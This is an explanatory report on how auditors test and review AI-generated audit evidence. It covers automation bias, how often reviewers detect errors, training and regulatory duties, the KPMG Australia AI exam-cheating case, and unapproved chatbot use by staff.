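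An auditor who wants to rely on the controller's monthly review tests its design and operation. To test the design, the auditor considers whether the review would catch a material error if the controller carried it out properly. To test the operation, the auditor picks several months, inspects the records, and may repeat the comparison. Asking the controller whether the review took place is not enough. The auditor also tests whether the report is complete and accurate, and whether the controller has the knowledge and authority to challenge it.

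In the repairs example, the auditor might pick March, July and October and find three signed reports with no difference above £25,000. The review passes the test of operation because the controller followed the procedure every time, but it fails on design because ten sites with errors just below the threshold could together misstate profit by far more than £1 million. If the review never leads to a question, the auditor also has little evidence that the controller would pursue one.

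The company has a material weakness if there is a reasonable possibility that a material misstatement would get past the review and no other control would catch it in time. Management must then report that its internal control is not effective, even if someone corrects the accounts before publication. The auditor can't rely on the review and has to do more direct testing, such as tracing equipment purchases to invoices.

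AI controls are harder to test than earlier automated controls. If ordinary software blocks every payment without a purchase order, an auditor may need to test the rule only once, provided that the company controls changes to the program. An AI model may give a different answer to the same input on another day, and a vendor may update it. The auditor therefore needs more test cases and a record of which version ran when. SEC staff expect the design to be understood, which is still possible for a model whose inner workings are opaque if the auditor can examine its inputs, prompts, thresholds and change controls.

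### When both sides use similar models

An auditor's AI may share weaknesses with the company AI whose work it checks, just as a checking model can share them with the agent it checks. Benchek and colleagues examined low-scoring attempts by their three best models and found "strikingly similar" patterns of failure. Reasoning errors made up 59–79% of each model's failures, although the models did not necessarily fail on the same items.

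Suppose the company's model and the auditor's model each misread 50 of 1,000 contracts. If their errors are unrelated, they will both misread only two or three contracts and disagree on about 95, which the auditor can investigate. If they share 30 errors and give the same wrong answer each time, they will disagree on only 40. The accounts will look cleaner, but 30 errors will remain hidden instead of two or three.

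The auditor therefore also needs evidence that has not been interpreted by any model. For the miscoded repairs, the auditor could pick some of the £1,500 equipment purchases, visit the sites and ask to see the equipment.

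## Why reviewers miss errors

On a site visit, an auditor can gather evidence that no model has interpreted, but most AI output is only read at a desk by someone who decides whether to accept it. Experiments show that people both accept incorrect output and reject correct output.

### Accepting too much and accepting too little

Automation bias makes reviewers accept machine results too readily. India's audit regulator has warned auditors that they may trust a machine's results simply because the results appear credible, according to the Financial Express. For example, an auditor might read in a well-written AI summary that a contract contains no refund right, and move on without checking the contract.

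Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to discount advice because it comes from a machine. An auditor might accept a bank's estimate of its loan losses even though the firm's AI system flagged it as too low, when the same warning from a colleague would have led to an adjustment.

When AI output contradicts management's figures, as it often does, an auditor who dismisses it ends up trusting management, whose figures the audit is meant to test. Aversion to AI can still look like the safer fault, because auditors have a duty to be sceptical.

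Persuading reviewers to reject fewer correct AI outputs can also lead them to accept more wrong ones. For example, a wary reviewer checking 100 outputs, 90 right and 10 wrong, might accept 80 of the right ones and 4 of the wrong ones. If the firm then ran a campaign to build trust in its tools, the reviewer might accept 88 of the right ones and 8 of the wrong ones. Needless rejections would fall from 10 to 2, but the reviewer would accept twice as many errors. A campaign of warnings would do the reverse. To improve on both counts, the reviewer has to get better at telling right outputs from wrong ones, which a change of attitude alone won't achieve.

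In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. The workers believed that an AI had extracted the figures. Those with a more negative view of AI rejected more of the wrong figures, but also more of the right ones. They were more accurate overall, but four of the seven scored figures were wrong, which favoured people who rejected more. With a tool that is right 99% of the time, the same suspicion would mostly produce false alarms.

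### Auditors who discounted the machine

*Man Versus Machine* (Commerford, Dennis and colleagues, 2022), the best-known experiment on auditors, found that they proposed smaller adjustments to management's estimates when contradictory evidence came from their firm's AI system instead of a human specialist. The difference was larger when management had used relatively objective inputs. The experiment predates the spread of language models.

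According to an earlier draft of the study, *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, the participants were 170 senior associates at Big Four firms, with an average of four years' experience. They audited a fictional bank's allowance for loan losses, the amount it expects to lose on its loans. Their firm's evidence suggested that the bank had overstated its earnings by $28 million because it had overvalued the property securing its loans.

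Some participants read that the firm's valuation specialists had produced this evidence, and others read that an AI system called Amadeus had, but the evidence and the description of its reliability were the same for both groups. The researchers also varied whether the bank had valued the property by applying market data systematically or by relying on its loan officers' judgement.

| How the bank valued the property | Average adjustment, human specialist | Average adjustment, AI system |
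|---|---|---|
| Systematic use of market data | $19.8 million | $11.2 million |
| Loan officers' judgement | $22.1 million | $19.9 million |

When the bank's method looked systematic, auditors advised by the AI system proposed an adjustment 43% smaller than those advised by a specialist. On average, they would have left about $17 million of the suspected overstatement uncorrected, compared with $8 million for the specialist group. When the bank had relied on its loan officers, the difference between the groups was too small to distinguish from chance. Auditors seem to have discounted the AI only when management offered a systematic-looking alternative.

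The result is weaker than its reputation suggests. The draft excludes 29 people who failed questions about what they had just read, and with all 199 responses included, the interaction between the source of the evidence and the bank's method is no longer statistically significant. Only 4% of the participants had worked with AI on an audit, so their reactions may be a poor guide to those of auditors who now use it every week.

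In *What's Really Behind AI Aversion in Auditing?*, Peecher, Pietsch and colleagues (2026) argue that experienced auditors discount AI-supported advice less because of the AI than to protect their self-regard when firms emphasize digital skills so heavily. According to Moone's *Study* (2026), they recruited auditors through several major firms in the Netherlands and ran the experiments in person with pen and paper.

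Each auditor first wrote about either their weakest or strongest professional skill. They then assessed a client's discount rate, which converts expected future cash into a value today. A valuation specialist advised them that the client's rate was aggressive. All the auditors received the same advice, but some read that the specialist had relied heavily on AI and others read that the specialist had relied on it less.

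Auditors who had written about their weakest skills, which often included data analytics and IT, gave less weight to a specialist's advice when it relied heavily on AI, and thought the specialist less competent. The effect disappeared among those who had written about their strengths. In a second experiment, auditors who wrote about their strengths gave AI-reliant advice more weight than a control group did, whose members wrote about their commute. The article by Peecher and colleagues gives the direction of these effects but not their size.

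Because the advice in these experiments was always good, the results can't show whether the writing exercise made auditors better judges of AI-supported advice or just more willing to take it. If it only made them more willing, a firm that adopted the exercise would get less aversion but more automation bias. Giving some of the auditors bad advice would show which effect the exercise had.

Gies Business' *Study* (2025) describes two experiments by Jenny Ulla and Benjamin Commerford on valuing a patent. One involved experienced auditors, and the other involved people with business training who stood in for company managers. Participants relied more on an algorithm that learned from new data than on a static one, mainly when the patent's value was very uncertain. This is worrying because an algorithm that keeps learning can still be wrong, and its errors are hardest to catch when the estimate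 is uncertain.

Auditors who are too averse to AI miss out on tools that can be very useful. CPA Practice Advisor's *Auditors Once Feared AI Would Take Their Jobs* describes a study in which novice auditors with generative AI identified more relevant fraud risks than experienced auditors without it. Experienced auditors with AI did best. The study compared how many relevant risks they found, but reviewers also need to recognise wrong suggestions.

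### How many errors reviewers find

In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) report the closest test of how finance staff review AI drafts. They gave 813 managers in finance and human resources 20 minutes to review up to five documents containing deliberate errors. The finance managers reviewed budget reports. Some managers read that they had drafted the documents with an AI tool, others that an AI employee named ALEX-3 had written them, and others that a human employee named Alex had, but the documents were identical across these groups.

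Managers who believed they were reviewing an AI tool's work found about 41% of the errors, and about 30% of the items they flagged were not errors. On average, managers did no measurably better or worse when they thought a colleague had written the draft. Much of what looks like automation bias may therefore be the ordinary difficulty of checking someone else's work in a hurry.

The label did affect managers whose companies already list AI agents on their organisation charts. In this group, calling the author an AI employee instead of an AI tool lowered the share of errors found by 7 percentage points, from 37%. The managers also assigned themselves 9 percentage points less of the responsibility for the documents, and the AI system 8 points more.

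This result needs caution because 23% of managers in the initial survey worked at such companies, so probably only about 60 of them were in each of the three label groups. BCG's summary of Kropp, Bedard and colleagues' *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) reports an 18% fall in errors identified but doesn't mention the subgroup. HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* also presents the effect as general, which is more than the March 2026 draft supports.

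Whether reviewers catch an error depends more on the kind of error than on the label. Beck and colleagues put several kinds of error into the figures that online workers checked. The workers caught 82% of the figures with a wrong digit and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those that required them to apply the rules for what counts as a company's emissions. They spent about as long on wrong figures (54 seconds on average) as on right ones (55 seconds).

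An auditor knows accounting rules far better than an online worker knows emissions rules, and should do better than 31%. But the ranking probably carries over. A wrong date in a lease summary is easier to spot than a service agreement that the tool has wrongly treated as a lease. Fluent text also removes warning signs such as misspelt names and muddled paragraphs, from which managers could tell that a junior had rushed. A language model can write equally polished paragraphs about a real clause and an invented one.

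Time pressure makes reviewers more likely to miss errors. Wiles and colleagues allowed an average of four minutes a document, and an auditor close to a filing deadline may not have much more. Beck and colleagues cite earlier research in which people anchored more on an AI's suggestion when they had less time. In their own experiment, the workers who took longest caught more of the errors, though they also rejected more correct figures.

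People working with AI don't always do better than people working without it. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (2026) reports on 288 researchers, assigned to 103 teams, who tried to reproduce published social science results and find coding errors. The work resembles an auditor redoing a client's calculation. Teams that used ChatGPT as an assistant did better than teams that left most of the work to it, but no better than teams without AI. Newer models might change that ranking.

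### Rare errors and accurate tools

A tool that is usually right gives its users little reason to keep checking. Breakthrough Journal's *When the Machine Is Usually Right* argues that this is a greater danger than the tool's errors.

People are more likely to miss something when it is rare, even when no machine advises them. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in simulated baggage scans. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. These percentages don't transfer to auditing, because audit documents are different from baggage scans and an auditor can take far longer over each one. But an auditor whose last 200 summaries were correct has learned to expect no errors, just as the searchers had learned to expect no tools.

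Expertise helps reviewers catch AI errors, but even experts miss many. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen, Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists classified breast scans with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The least experienced classified about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. These radiologists were trained for this work and could see the scans, whereas an auditor who reads only the AI summary of a contract has less information to catch errors with.

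Review may also be duller than the work it replaces. In *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors' Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, Holmstrom and Peters propose two experiments to test whether automation reduces auditors' motivation and so worsens their judgement on the next task.

### Fewer errors and a weaker check

The number of errors that get past a review depends on the tool and the reviewer together:

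errors missed = outputs × error rate × (1 − detection rate)

The figures below are illustrative. An older tool makes errors in 2% of its outputs, and reviewers catch 70% of those errors. The firm replaces it with a tool that makes errors in 0.5% of its outputs, but reviewers grow used to correct answers and now catch 40% of the errors.

| | Older tool | Newer tool |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 1,000 | 1,000 |
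| Outputs with an error | 20 | 5 |
| Share of errors that reviewers catch | 70% | 40% |
| Errors caught | 14 | 2 |
| Errors missed | 6 | 3 |

The new tool halves the number of missed errors even though the human check has become much weaker. Without any human review, the firm would miss five errors, which is still fewer than before. A firm that tracks only the total number of missed errors will see an improvement and may never notice that its reviewers have become less effective.

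The review also now takes much more time for each error it finds. If reviewing an output takes 15 minutes, the firm spends 250 hours on 1,000 outputs. It finds one error for every 18 hours of review with the older tool, and one for every 125 hours with the newer one. Individual reviewers also get little practice at finding errors. Someone who reviews 50 outputs a year has a 64% chance of receiving at least one error from the older tool, but only a 22% chance from the newer one, and may well overlook it.

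An audit can become riskier even as reviewers miss fewer errors in total. Suppose one of the older tool's 20 errors is material, and the newer tool eliminates only minor ones, so one of its five errors is material. If reviewers catch material errors at the same rate as others, the chance of missing the material one rises from 30% to 60%, while the number of missed errors halves.

The newer tool may reduce material errors as much as minor ones. In that case, it would make an average of 0.25 material errors per 1,000 outputs, and reviewers would miss an average of 0.15 per 1,000, half as many as with the older tool. A firm can't tell from its overall error rate whether this has happened. It needs to count material errors separately and measure how many of them its reviewers find.

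How often reviewers disagree with a tool doesn't measure how well they catch its errors. Spanish police use VioGén, a system that scores the risk of repeat domestic violence, and an external audit found that officers followed its recommendation 95% of the time, according to People Managing People's *Who Gets to Disagree With the Model?*. This may reflect justified trust or a loss of independent judgement. If an audit tool is right 94% of the time, a reviewer who rejects 5% of its outputs could be catching five of every six errors, or missing all of them by rejecting only correct outputs.

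### Forming a view first

Grant Thornton's trial method, in which auditors form a judgement before they see the AI's, has some experimental support. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared several ways of presenting AI advice to people choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Designs that made people think before they took the advice, for example by making them decide first, reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations did. People liked these designs least, so auditors may look for ways around them.

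Having auditors write down a conclusion before they see the tool's output takes time, which the firm hoped to save. It could also encourage algorithm aversion, because an auditor who has already written down a conclusion may defend it even when the tool is right. Writing down the reasons as well would at least give the auditor something specific to compare with the output. The method seems best suited to a few important judgements, such as whether a company can survive another year.

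### Planting errors

A firm can insert known errors into the outputs its auditors review, then count how many they catch. This is the most direct way to measure detection, and it also makes errors less rare. In baggage-screening experiments published in 2007, Wolfe and colleagues found that short practice sessions with many targets and full feedback helped people keep finding rare targets afterwards.

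A single test gives a firm only a rough estimate of its detection rate. If a team catches 8 of 20 planted errors, the estimate is 40%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 64%. Pooling results across teams would narrow the interval. As in tests of a checking model, the planted errors should resemble the ones the tool makes. The firm also has to remove every planted error before anyone relies on the work, so practice files are safer than live audits.

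### Highlighting uncertainty

A tool could flag the statements to which it assigns the lowest confidence, so that reviewers spend their time where it is most useful. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that senior accountants in Choi and Xie's study used such signals better than junior staff did. Juniors now do much of the first review, so the flags may go to the people least able to use them.

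Flags can also draw attention away from unflagged items. Reviewers caught 14 of the older tool's 20 errors. If the tool had flagged 12 of the 20, reviewers might have caught 90% of those, or about 11. But if they took the absence of a flag as reassurance and caught only 40% of the other eight, they would have found about three more. The total would still be 14, and the missed errors would now be mostly ones where the tool's confidence was high.

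### Adding a second reviewer

Two reviewers who each catch 40% of errors would together catch 64% if they worked independently. Of the newer tool's five errors, they would miss about two, while one reviewer would miss three. But a manager who knows that a senior has already checked a paper may read it less carefully. If the manager catches only 10% of what the senior missed, the pair catch 46%, six percentage points more than the senior alone.

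Evidence from aviation suggests that adding a second reviewer may not reduce errors. In *Automation Bias and Errors*, Skitka, Mosier, Burdick and colleagues (2000) compared two-person crews with people working alone on simulated flight tasks. The crews were as likely as individuals to follow a wrong instruction from the automated system and to miss a problem it failed to report.

The option of a second review can also become an excuse. In Wiles and colleagues' AI-tool group, 98% of managers asked for one when requests carried no penalty, compared with 45% when unnecessary requests were penalized. Among managers at companies that list AI agents on their charts, the "AI employee" label raised such requests by 22 percentage points and lowered the share of errors they found. Some of those requests were sensible, since these managers also became better at matching their requests to how badly they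 had done. But a second reviewer who gets the same output and no source documents is poorly equipped to find errors.

### Holding people accountable for the process

People check more carefully when they expect to have to justify what they did. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, found that people who had to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors with an automated aid. A small financial reward seems to do less. Beck and colleagues offered half of their workers a £0.75 bonus for finishing in the top 10% for accuracy, but the bonus had no meaningful effect.

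Auditors are already accountable for whether their conclusions are right, but this is a weak incentive in day-to-day review because most missed errors never come to light. A manager can instead ask how an auditor reached a conclusion, including which source pages they opened and what they expected to find. An auditor who expects these questions has a reason to open the pages. If the firm turns the questions into a form, though, auditors may learn to fill it in without doing the checking.

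The design of the review form also affects how many errors reviewers catch. Beck and colleagues told some workers to supply the right figure whenever they rejected one. These workers let more errors through but also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy did not suffer. In an audit, however, a missed error usually does more harm than a false alarm. If an auditor can accept a summary with one click but has to write three paragraphs to reject it, the auditor has an incentive to accept it. Asking for the supporting page with every acceptance would even out the effort.

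In a qualitative study by Seethamraju and Hecimovic, audit firms said they planned to manage automation bias and complacency through controlled deployment, visibility of the tool and training for junior auditors. These plans are reasonable, but the evidence for them is the firms' own description rather than a measured rate of error detection.

### Ben Green's objection to human oversight

The legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green has argued that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that called for people to oversee algorithms in government. He found that, on the evidence, people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies rely on.

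In his view, the policies then make matters worse by giving a false sense of security. An agency can adopt a flawed tool because a person will supposedly catch its mistakes, and when the person doesn't, they get the blame rather than the agency that chose the tool or the vendor that built it. Tech Policy Press' *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* similarly warns that oversight can become "procedural theater", present in the workflow but too weak to protect anyone.

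Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, rather than simply remove the person. The public could then review that case before the agency adopted the tool.

Much of this applies to audit, where a central team selects the tool and an engagement partner who had no say in the choice answers for its output. But audit firms don't rely on the reviewer alone. They test tools before release, other audit procedures may reveal what a summary missed, and regulators inspect the work. Green, by contrast, was writing about government decisions on matters like bail and benefits, where a single official may be the only check.

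But this reply is weaker than it looks, because the safeguards are not independent. The FRC lets a firm tolerate more errors from a tool when people will review its output. Suppose a firm accepts a 5% error rate because it assumes reviewers will catch 80% of the errors, leaving 1% of outputs wrong. If they catch only 41%, the rate Wiles and colleagues measured, about 3% will be wrong. The firm will then have relied on review to justify a tool it would otherwise have rejected, which is what Green warns about.

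People in the loop do more than catch errors. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) distinguishes several roles for them, such as stepping in when a system fails, explaining a decision and bearing responsibility for it. An engagement partner fills some of these roles even if they never find a mistake in an AI summary, and investors need someone who can refuse to sign the audit report. These are good reasons to keep a person in charge, but not to count that person as an error check when the firm decides how accurate the tool must be.

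For audit firms, the most useful part of Green's argument seems to be his demand for evidence, which would not be hard to meet. A firm that already tests a tool on 300 contracts could give the resulting summaries to ordinary auditors, under ordinary deadlines, and count the errors they catch. It could then set the tool's permitted error rate based on how many errors its reviewers catch.

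## Training reviewers and setting rules for use

A firm whose reviewers catch only four errors in ten can, to some extent, choose between training them to catch more and restricting how they use the tool so that fewer errors reach them. The FRC puts training and rules in the same group of safeguards.

### What a reviewer has to be able to do

A firm might certify a lease-summarising tool for property leases written in English. An auditor might then want to use it at a haulage company that rents both depots and trucks.

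The auditor first has to recognise that the truck leases fall outside the approved use. The FRC suggests that firms give staff clear criteria for when to use a tool. Certification tests can show where a tool performs badly.

For the depots, the auditor needs to upload each signed lease with all its amendments. If the tool accepts free prompts, the auditor also has to describe the task precisely. The FRC gives the example of a prompt containing only a request to summarize a complex document. The tool may then shorten every part by a similar amount, so that a page on parking gets as much space as the clause that sets the rent. The auditor could write a better prompt by naming the terms that matter to the audit, requesting a clause number for each statement, and telling the tool to flag where it is unsure.

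Knowing which errors the tool tends to make helps an auditor use its lease summary. If it has often missed break clauses (which let a tenant leave early) in appendices, the auditor should read the appendices. The auditor also has to understand the summary's limits, because a tool built to extract rents and dates may leave out a promise to clean up the site, which could require an entry in the accounts.

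If a break clause is missing, the auditor should correct the audit file and tell the team that maintains the tool. The FRC's list of training topics covers every step except telling that team. The FRC does recommend that firms monitor tools for patterns of failure and use the results to plan further training, but monitoring is much harder if users don't know where to report problems.

Each of these abilities suggests a practical exercise:

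| What the auditor has to do | An exercise that would test it |
|---|---|
| Know when not to use the tool | Sort ten documents into those the tool may and may not process |
| Supply sound inputs | Spot the missing amendment in a lease file before uploading it |
| Recognise known errors | Check a summary that lacks a break clause |
| Understand the limits | List the audit work still needed after an error-free summary |
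| Report a fault | Send the missing clause to the right team through the firm's own system |

### What firms teach

The FRC found that in 2024 the six largest UK firms were more likely to supply guidance or templates than formal training for less widely used tools. One firm tagged each tool with the groups of staff permitted to use it, and used the tags to decide who needed which training. This seems a better approach, because a rarely used tool can damage an audit as much as a popular one.

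People disagree about how much technical knowledge auditors need. Akber Datoo told Raconteur that reviewing reports influenced by AI requires a working knowledge of data science and algorithms, and that most auditors lack it. Clare Walsh called for basic theoretical knowledge of how the systems work. Phil Broadbery, head of technology at the audit firm PKF Littlejohn, wanted junior auditors to learn how AI works, what its limits are and how to question its outputs.

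If training time is short, a tool's known errors probably deserve more of it than how neural networks work. Some theory is useful, because an auditor who knows that models can lose detail in long documents has a reason to split up a 300-page contract. But auditors can't learn from theory that a particular tool misses break clauses in appendices. A tool's errors can also change with every update, which is one reason to follow the FRC's advice and treat training as continuous.

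In the FRC's two worked examples, the content of the training depends on the tool. Auditors who use the board-minutes tool don't write prompts and need little judgement about when to use it, so their training focuses on review and covers the errors the firm saw in testing. For the contract-review tool, auditors also learn which audits and contracts suit it, how to test the contracts it selects, and how to decide the questions it refers to them.

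### Whether training helps people find errors

Some experimental evidence suggests that training works better against one kind of error than another. In the flight simulations by Skitka and colleagues that compared crews with individuals, training about automation bias made people less likely to follow a wrong instruction from the system, but no better at noticing problems the system had failed to report. Auditing is a different task, but omissions are hard to find there too. A course on automation bias might lead an auditor to question an invented clause without helping them notice a missing one.

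Practice on planted errors exposes reviewers to far more errors than ordinary work does. If a tool is right 99.5% of the time, an auditor who reviews 50 of its outputs a year will meet one error every four years on average. At that rate, it would take 80 years to meet as many errors as an exercise with 20 planted ones contains.

A firm could test whether its own course works by randomly assigning half of a group of auditors to take it before the exercise and half afterwards. If the course raises the detection rate from 40% to 55%, each half must make about 170 attempts at finding an error for the firm to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. With ten errors per person, that means 17 auditors in each half. In practice, the firm would need somewhat more auditors, because a person who finds one error is more likely to find the next.

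The exercise should include correct documents too, to show whether the course has improved auditors' judgement or only made them more suspicious.

### Which training duties are binding

The FRC's guidance only suggests training, but in the United States training becomes a duty once the PCAOB's *QC 1000, A Firm's System of Quality Control* takes effect. Under the standard, firms should provide mandatory training at least once a year to develop and maintain their staff's competence. They also need policies to ensure that people who work on an audit understand how to use technology when they obtain and evaluate evidence. These provisions don't mention AI or set a number of hours. PCAOB staff explain that the type and extent of training depend on a person's role, so the people who maintain a tool may take a different course from those who use it.

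QC 1000 defines competence as knowledge, skill and ability, and calls for both qualitative and quantitative measures of it. A count of completed courses is quantitative, but it measures only attendance. In another answer, PCAOB staff give the example of a firm that tracks training with a completion report and decides that a few missing names don't matter. That decision is sensible for checking who took a course, but even a perfect report would not show who can find a missing clause.

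The European Union's AI Act covers far more organisations but requires less of them. Its original Article 4 required organisations that provide or use AI systems to ensure sufficient AI literacy among their staff. The revised wording requires them only to take measures that support AI literacy, according to Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*. They don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The amended Act came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

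The duty applies to any organisation that uses AI at work in the EU, so it covers company finance departments as well as audit firms. It can also apply to organisations elsewhere if someone uses the AI's output in the EU (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A London audit firm that sends AI-assisted work to a group auditor in Paris may therefore have to comply.

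The Act prescribes no course format or certificate. The German regulator Bundesnetzagentur recommends in *AI literacy* that organisations record what their training covered, how long it lasted and who took part, and regularly evaluate whether it met its aims, though the evaluation is not a legal requirement. It also warns that a lack of AI literacy can breach the duty of care, particularly if it leads to harm.

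### The KPMG Australia case

In July 2025, a partner at KPMG Australia completed a mandatory course on using AI. The partner broke the firm's rules by uploading the course's reference manual, which participants had to download, to an AI tool to answer an exam question. KPMG fined the partner A$10,000 and made them retake the test, according to The Irish Times' *KPMG partner in Australia fined over using AI to pass AI test* (2026).

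HCAMag's *KPMG partner fined over AI exam breach* reported that the partner was a registered company auditor. KPMG's systems detected the upload in August. Until then, the firm's completion records would have given no reason to doubt that the partner had learned the material.

KPMG caught 28 people using AI to cheat in internal tests in one financial year, including one partner and 27 managers or more junior staff (Goreja, 2026, *KPMG partner fined A$10,000 for using AI tools to cheat in test*). This is a tiny share of the firm's roughly 10,000 people, but it includes only those KPMG's monitoring caught. The firm had found cases as soon as it began monitoring in 2024. It responded with an education campaign and technology that blocks access to AI during tests. Its chief executive, Andrew Yates, called the problem "a very hard thing to get on top of".

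Outsiders may hear nothing about such cases. Australian audit firms have no duty to report them to the corporate regulator, ASIC, and individual partners are supposed to report themselves to their professional bodies. This partner did so, and Chartered Accountants Australia and New Zealand opened an investigation. But ASIC said that KPMG had not reported any cheating with AI before the press mentioned some of the cases in December 2025. KPMG voluntarily gave ASIC the information after the regulator contacted it.

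Auditors cheated on training tests well before they had chatbots. The PCAOB fined KPMG Australia $450,000 in 2021 over cheating on internal tests (Ho, 2021, *U.S. Audit Regulator Disciplines KPMG Australia for Cheating by its Auditors*). The regulator also fined KPMG's UK firm in 2022, partly for failing to deal with cheating, and the Dutch firms of Deloitte, PwC and EY a total of $8.5 million in 2025 (City AM, *KPMG partner fined for using AI to cheat on internal training*). QC 1000 now requires firms' integrity policies to cover training explicitly.

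AI makes this kind of cheating easier because people don't have to get the answers from a colleague. ACCA announced in December 2025 that its students would have to sit exams in person, according to Hindustan Times' *KPMG partner in Australia fined $7,000 for using AI to cheat*. Supervised exams make it more likely that candidates answer the questions themselves. But if a chatbot can answer a question from the manual, the question mostly tests whether someone can look things up. A firm could plant errors in an exercise, let people use AI as they will at work, and count how many errors they find.

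### Approved uses and prompts

Rules can reduce how much a firm has to teach. If a tool accepts only prompts that specialists have written and tested, auditors don't need to learn how to write them. If the firm permits only a few uses, its training can cover the likely errors in each one.

The FRC points out that even a large library of prompts can't match the variety that audit teams could write themselves. A firm can therefore leave more to its auditors' judgement where the stakes are low. It can also fix some settings centrally, such as how long an agent may run, and specify who reviews an output and what they must check.

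The FRC lists eight factors that may lead a firm to set stricter rules:

- The firm built the tool for one specific use.
- A deficient output would pose a significant risk to audit quality.
- Users' own prompts produce materially worse outputs than those of professional prompt engineers.
- The firm tested only a few prompts, settings and uses.
- The tool's performance varies with the prompt, settings or use.
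- Audit teams in a pilot did not consistently use the tool properly or in the right situations.
- Reviewers may not reliably find deficient outputs.
- A review works only if it includes certain steps or if people with certain skills carry it out.

The FRC doesn't weight the factors, so firms have to decide how much each one matters. They can settle some of these questions by testing. For example, a firm could run 50 leases through its library prompt and through prompts written by ordinary auditors. If 2 summaries from the library prompt and 11 from the auditors' prompts omit an important lease term, the firm has a good case for making the library prompt compulsory.

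The factor about unreliable reviewers probably applies to most tools. A firm that has never measured its own reviewers has little reason to assume they do much better than the managers in Wiles and colleagues' experiment, who missed more than half of the errors. On this evidence, firms should set strict rules for more of their tools than they might expect.

Strict rules can backfire, though. An auditor with an unusual contract may find that no approved prompt fits it. If the central team takes three days to approve a new one and the audit report is due tomorrow, the auditor may be tempted to use a public chatbot instead.

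### Unapproved tools

An auditor who pastes a contract into an unapproved chatbot is using a tool that the firm has not tested and may not know anyone is using. This may also send the client's confidential information outside the firm.

According to Thomson Reuters' *Actionable insights for tax and audit firm leaders*, 35% of tax and audit firm professionals use AI tools that their firm hasn't authorised. Such use leaves no log of what the person gave the tool, what it produced or whether anyone checked the output. Thomson Reuters sells authorised alternatives, so it has an interest in this finding. The survey covers tax work as well as auditing, and doesn't show how often people use these tools to produce audit evidence.

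Accountants seem to be no more careful about this than other professionals. The figure across all the professions in Thomson Reuters' *Future of Professionals Report 2026* (2026) is 34%. Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows* reported a Cybernews survey of more than 1,000 US employees in which the figure was 59%, and 93% among executives and senior managers. The surveys covered different groups, which may explain much of the gap. But if senior people break the rule most often, juniors are unlikely to take it seriously.

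In 2024, the six largest UK firms generally didn't monitor whether audit teams used only approved tools. The FRC found that they relied on technical barriers, such as blocking downloads of unauthorised software and removing outdated versions from staff devices. These barriers work well for programs that people have to install, but not for chatbots that run in a browser. A firm can block chatbot sites on its laptops, though not on an employee's own phone.

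Thomson Reuters advises large firms to name the permitted tools in their policies and to treat unapproved AI use partly as a sign of where those tools fall short. It suggests that a small practice approve one tool and write a single page on what the tool is for, who is responsible for its outputs and what to do when nobody can verify an output. That would be an improvement for many firms, since about 98% of accountants use AI regularly but barely one firm in five has an AI strategy, according to CPA Trendlines' *Accountants Race to Tame AI before AI Outruns the Practice*.

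Firms also encourage their staff to use AI. KPMG planned for its 2026 performance reviews to assess partners on their ability to use AI tools, the Hindustan Times reported. If "ability" means frequent use, the reviews will reward people who accept outputs quickly. A firm could instead credit people for finding errors and for deciding not to use a tool where it doesn't fit.

### Whether juniors still learn enough to review

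Training courses and rules add to what auditors learn on the job, but AI is taking over much of the work they used to learn from. KPMG's graduate intake fell by a third, from 1,399 in 2023 to 942 in 2025, according to Raconteur. Broadbery asked how the industry could train the next generation if AI collects and validates the evidence and does the basic analysis. He said cutting hiring because AI does the work was very short-term, and he expected the consequences to show in five to ten years.

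The intake figures don't prove that AI caused the fall, since firms also hire fewer graduates when business is slow. PwC has cut its entry-level hiring far less. In the surveys that CPA Trendlines collected, 77% of accountants worried that AI was removing the first step on the career ladder, but that doesn't show whether they are right.

If 40% of graduates stay for five years and become reviewers, an intake of 1,399 yields 560 reviewers and an intake of 942 yields 377. To get 560 from the smaller intake, the firm would have to keep 59%. If each reviewer also has more AI output to check, the shortage will be worse than this calculation shows. The firm won't notice the shortage straight away, because today's reviewers trained under the old system.

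KPMG, by contrast, argues that its agents could free juniors from routine tasks and let them start on work that requires judgement much sooner. Broadbery also wants juniors to be exposed to such work earlier. Tracing invoices can be tedious, and an auditor who has traced fifty may learn little more from tracing hundreds.

The evidence so far doesn't settle the dispute. The studies of radiologists and of accountants who use AI suggest that experience helps people oversee it, but neither shows that they have to gain that experience through routine work.

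Keeping some manual work for its training value is a sensible precaution. Thomson Reuters advises firms to decide which tasks early-career staff still need to do, before AI takes over those tasks by default. For example, a first-year auditor could prepare ten working papers a year by hand and then compare them with the AI's versions. If a paper takes 7.5 hours to prepare and 45 minutes to review, this would take an extra 67.5 hours, or about 4% of a 1,700-hour working year. The firm would also get ten independent checks of its AI tool from each junior.

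The FRC acknowledges that human knowledge and expertise may erode over time, but it classes this as a risk to the organisation and leaves it out of guidance that covers only the quality of audits that use AI. That exclusion is hard to defend over a longer period, because the guidance relies on competent reviewers as a safeguard, and a firm that stops developing them will eventually produce worse audits.

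## How staff report concerns about an AI tool

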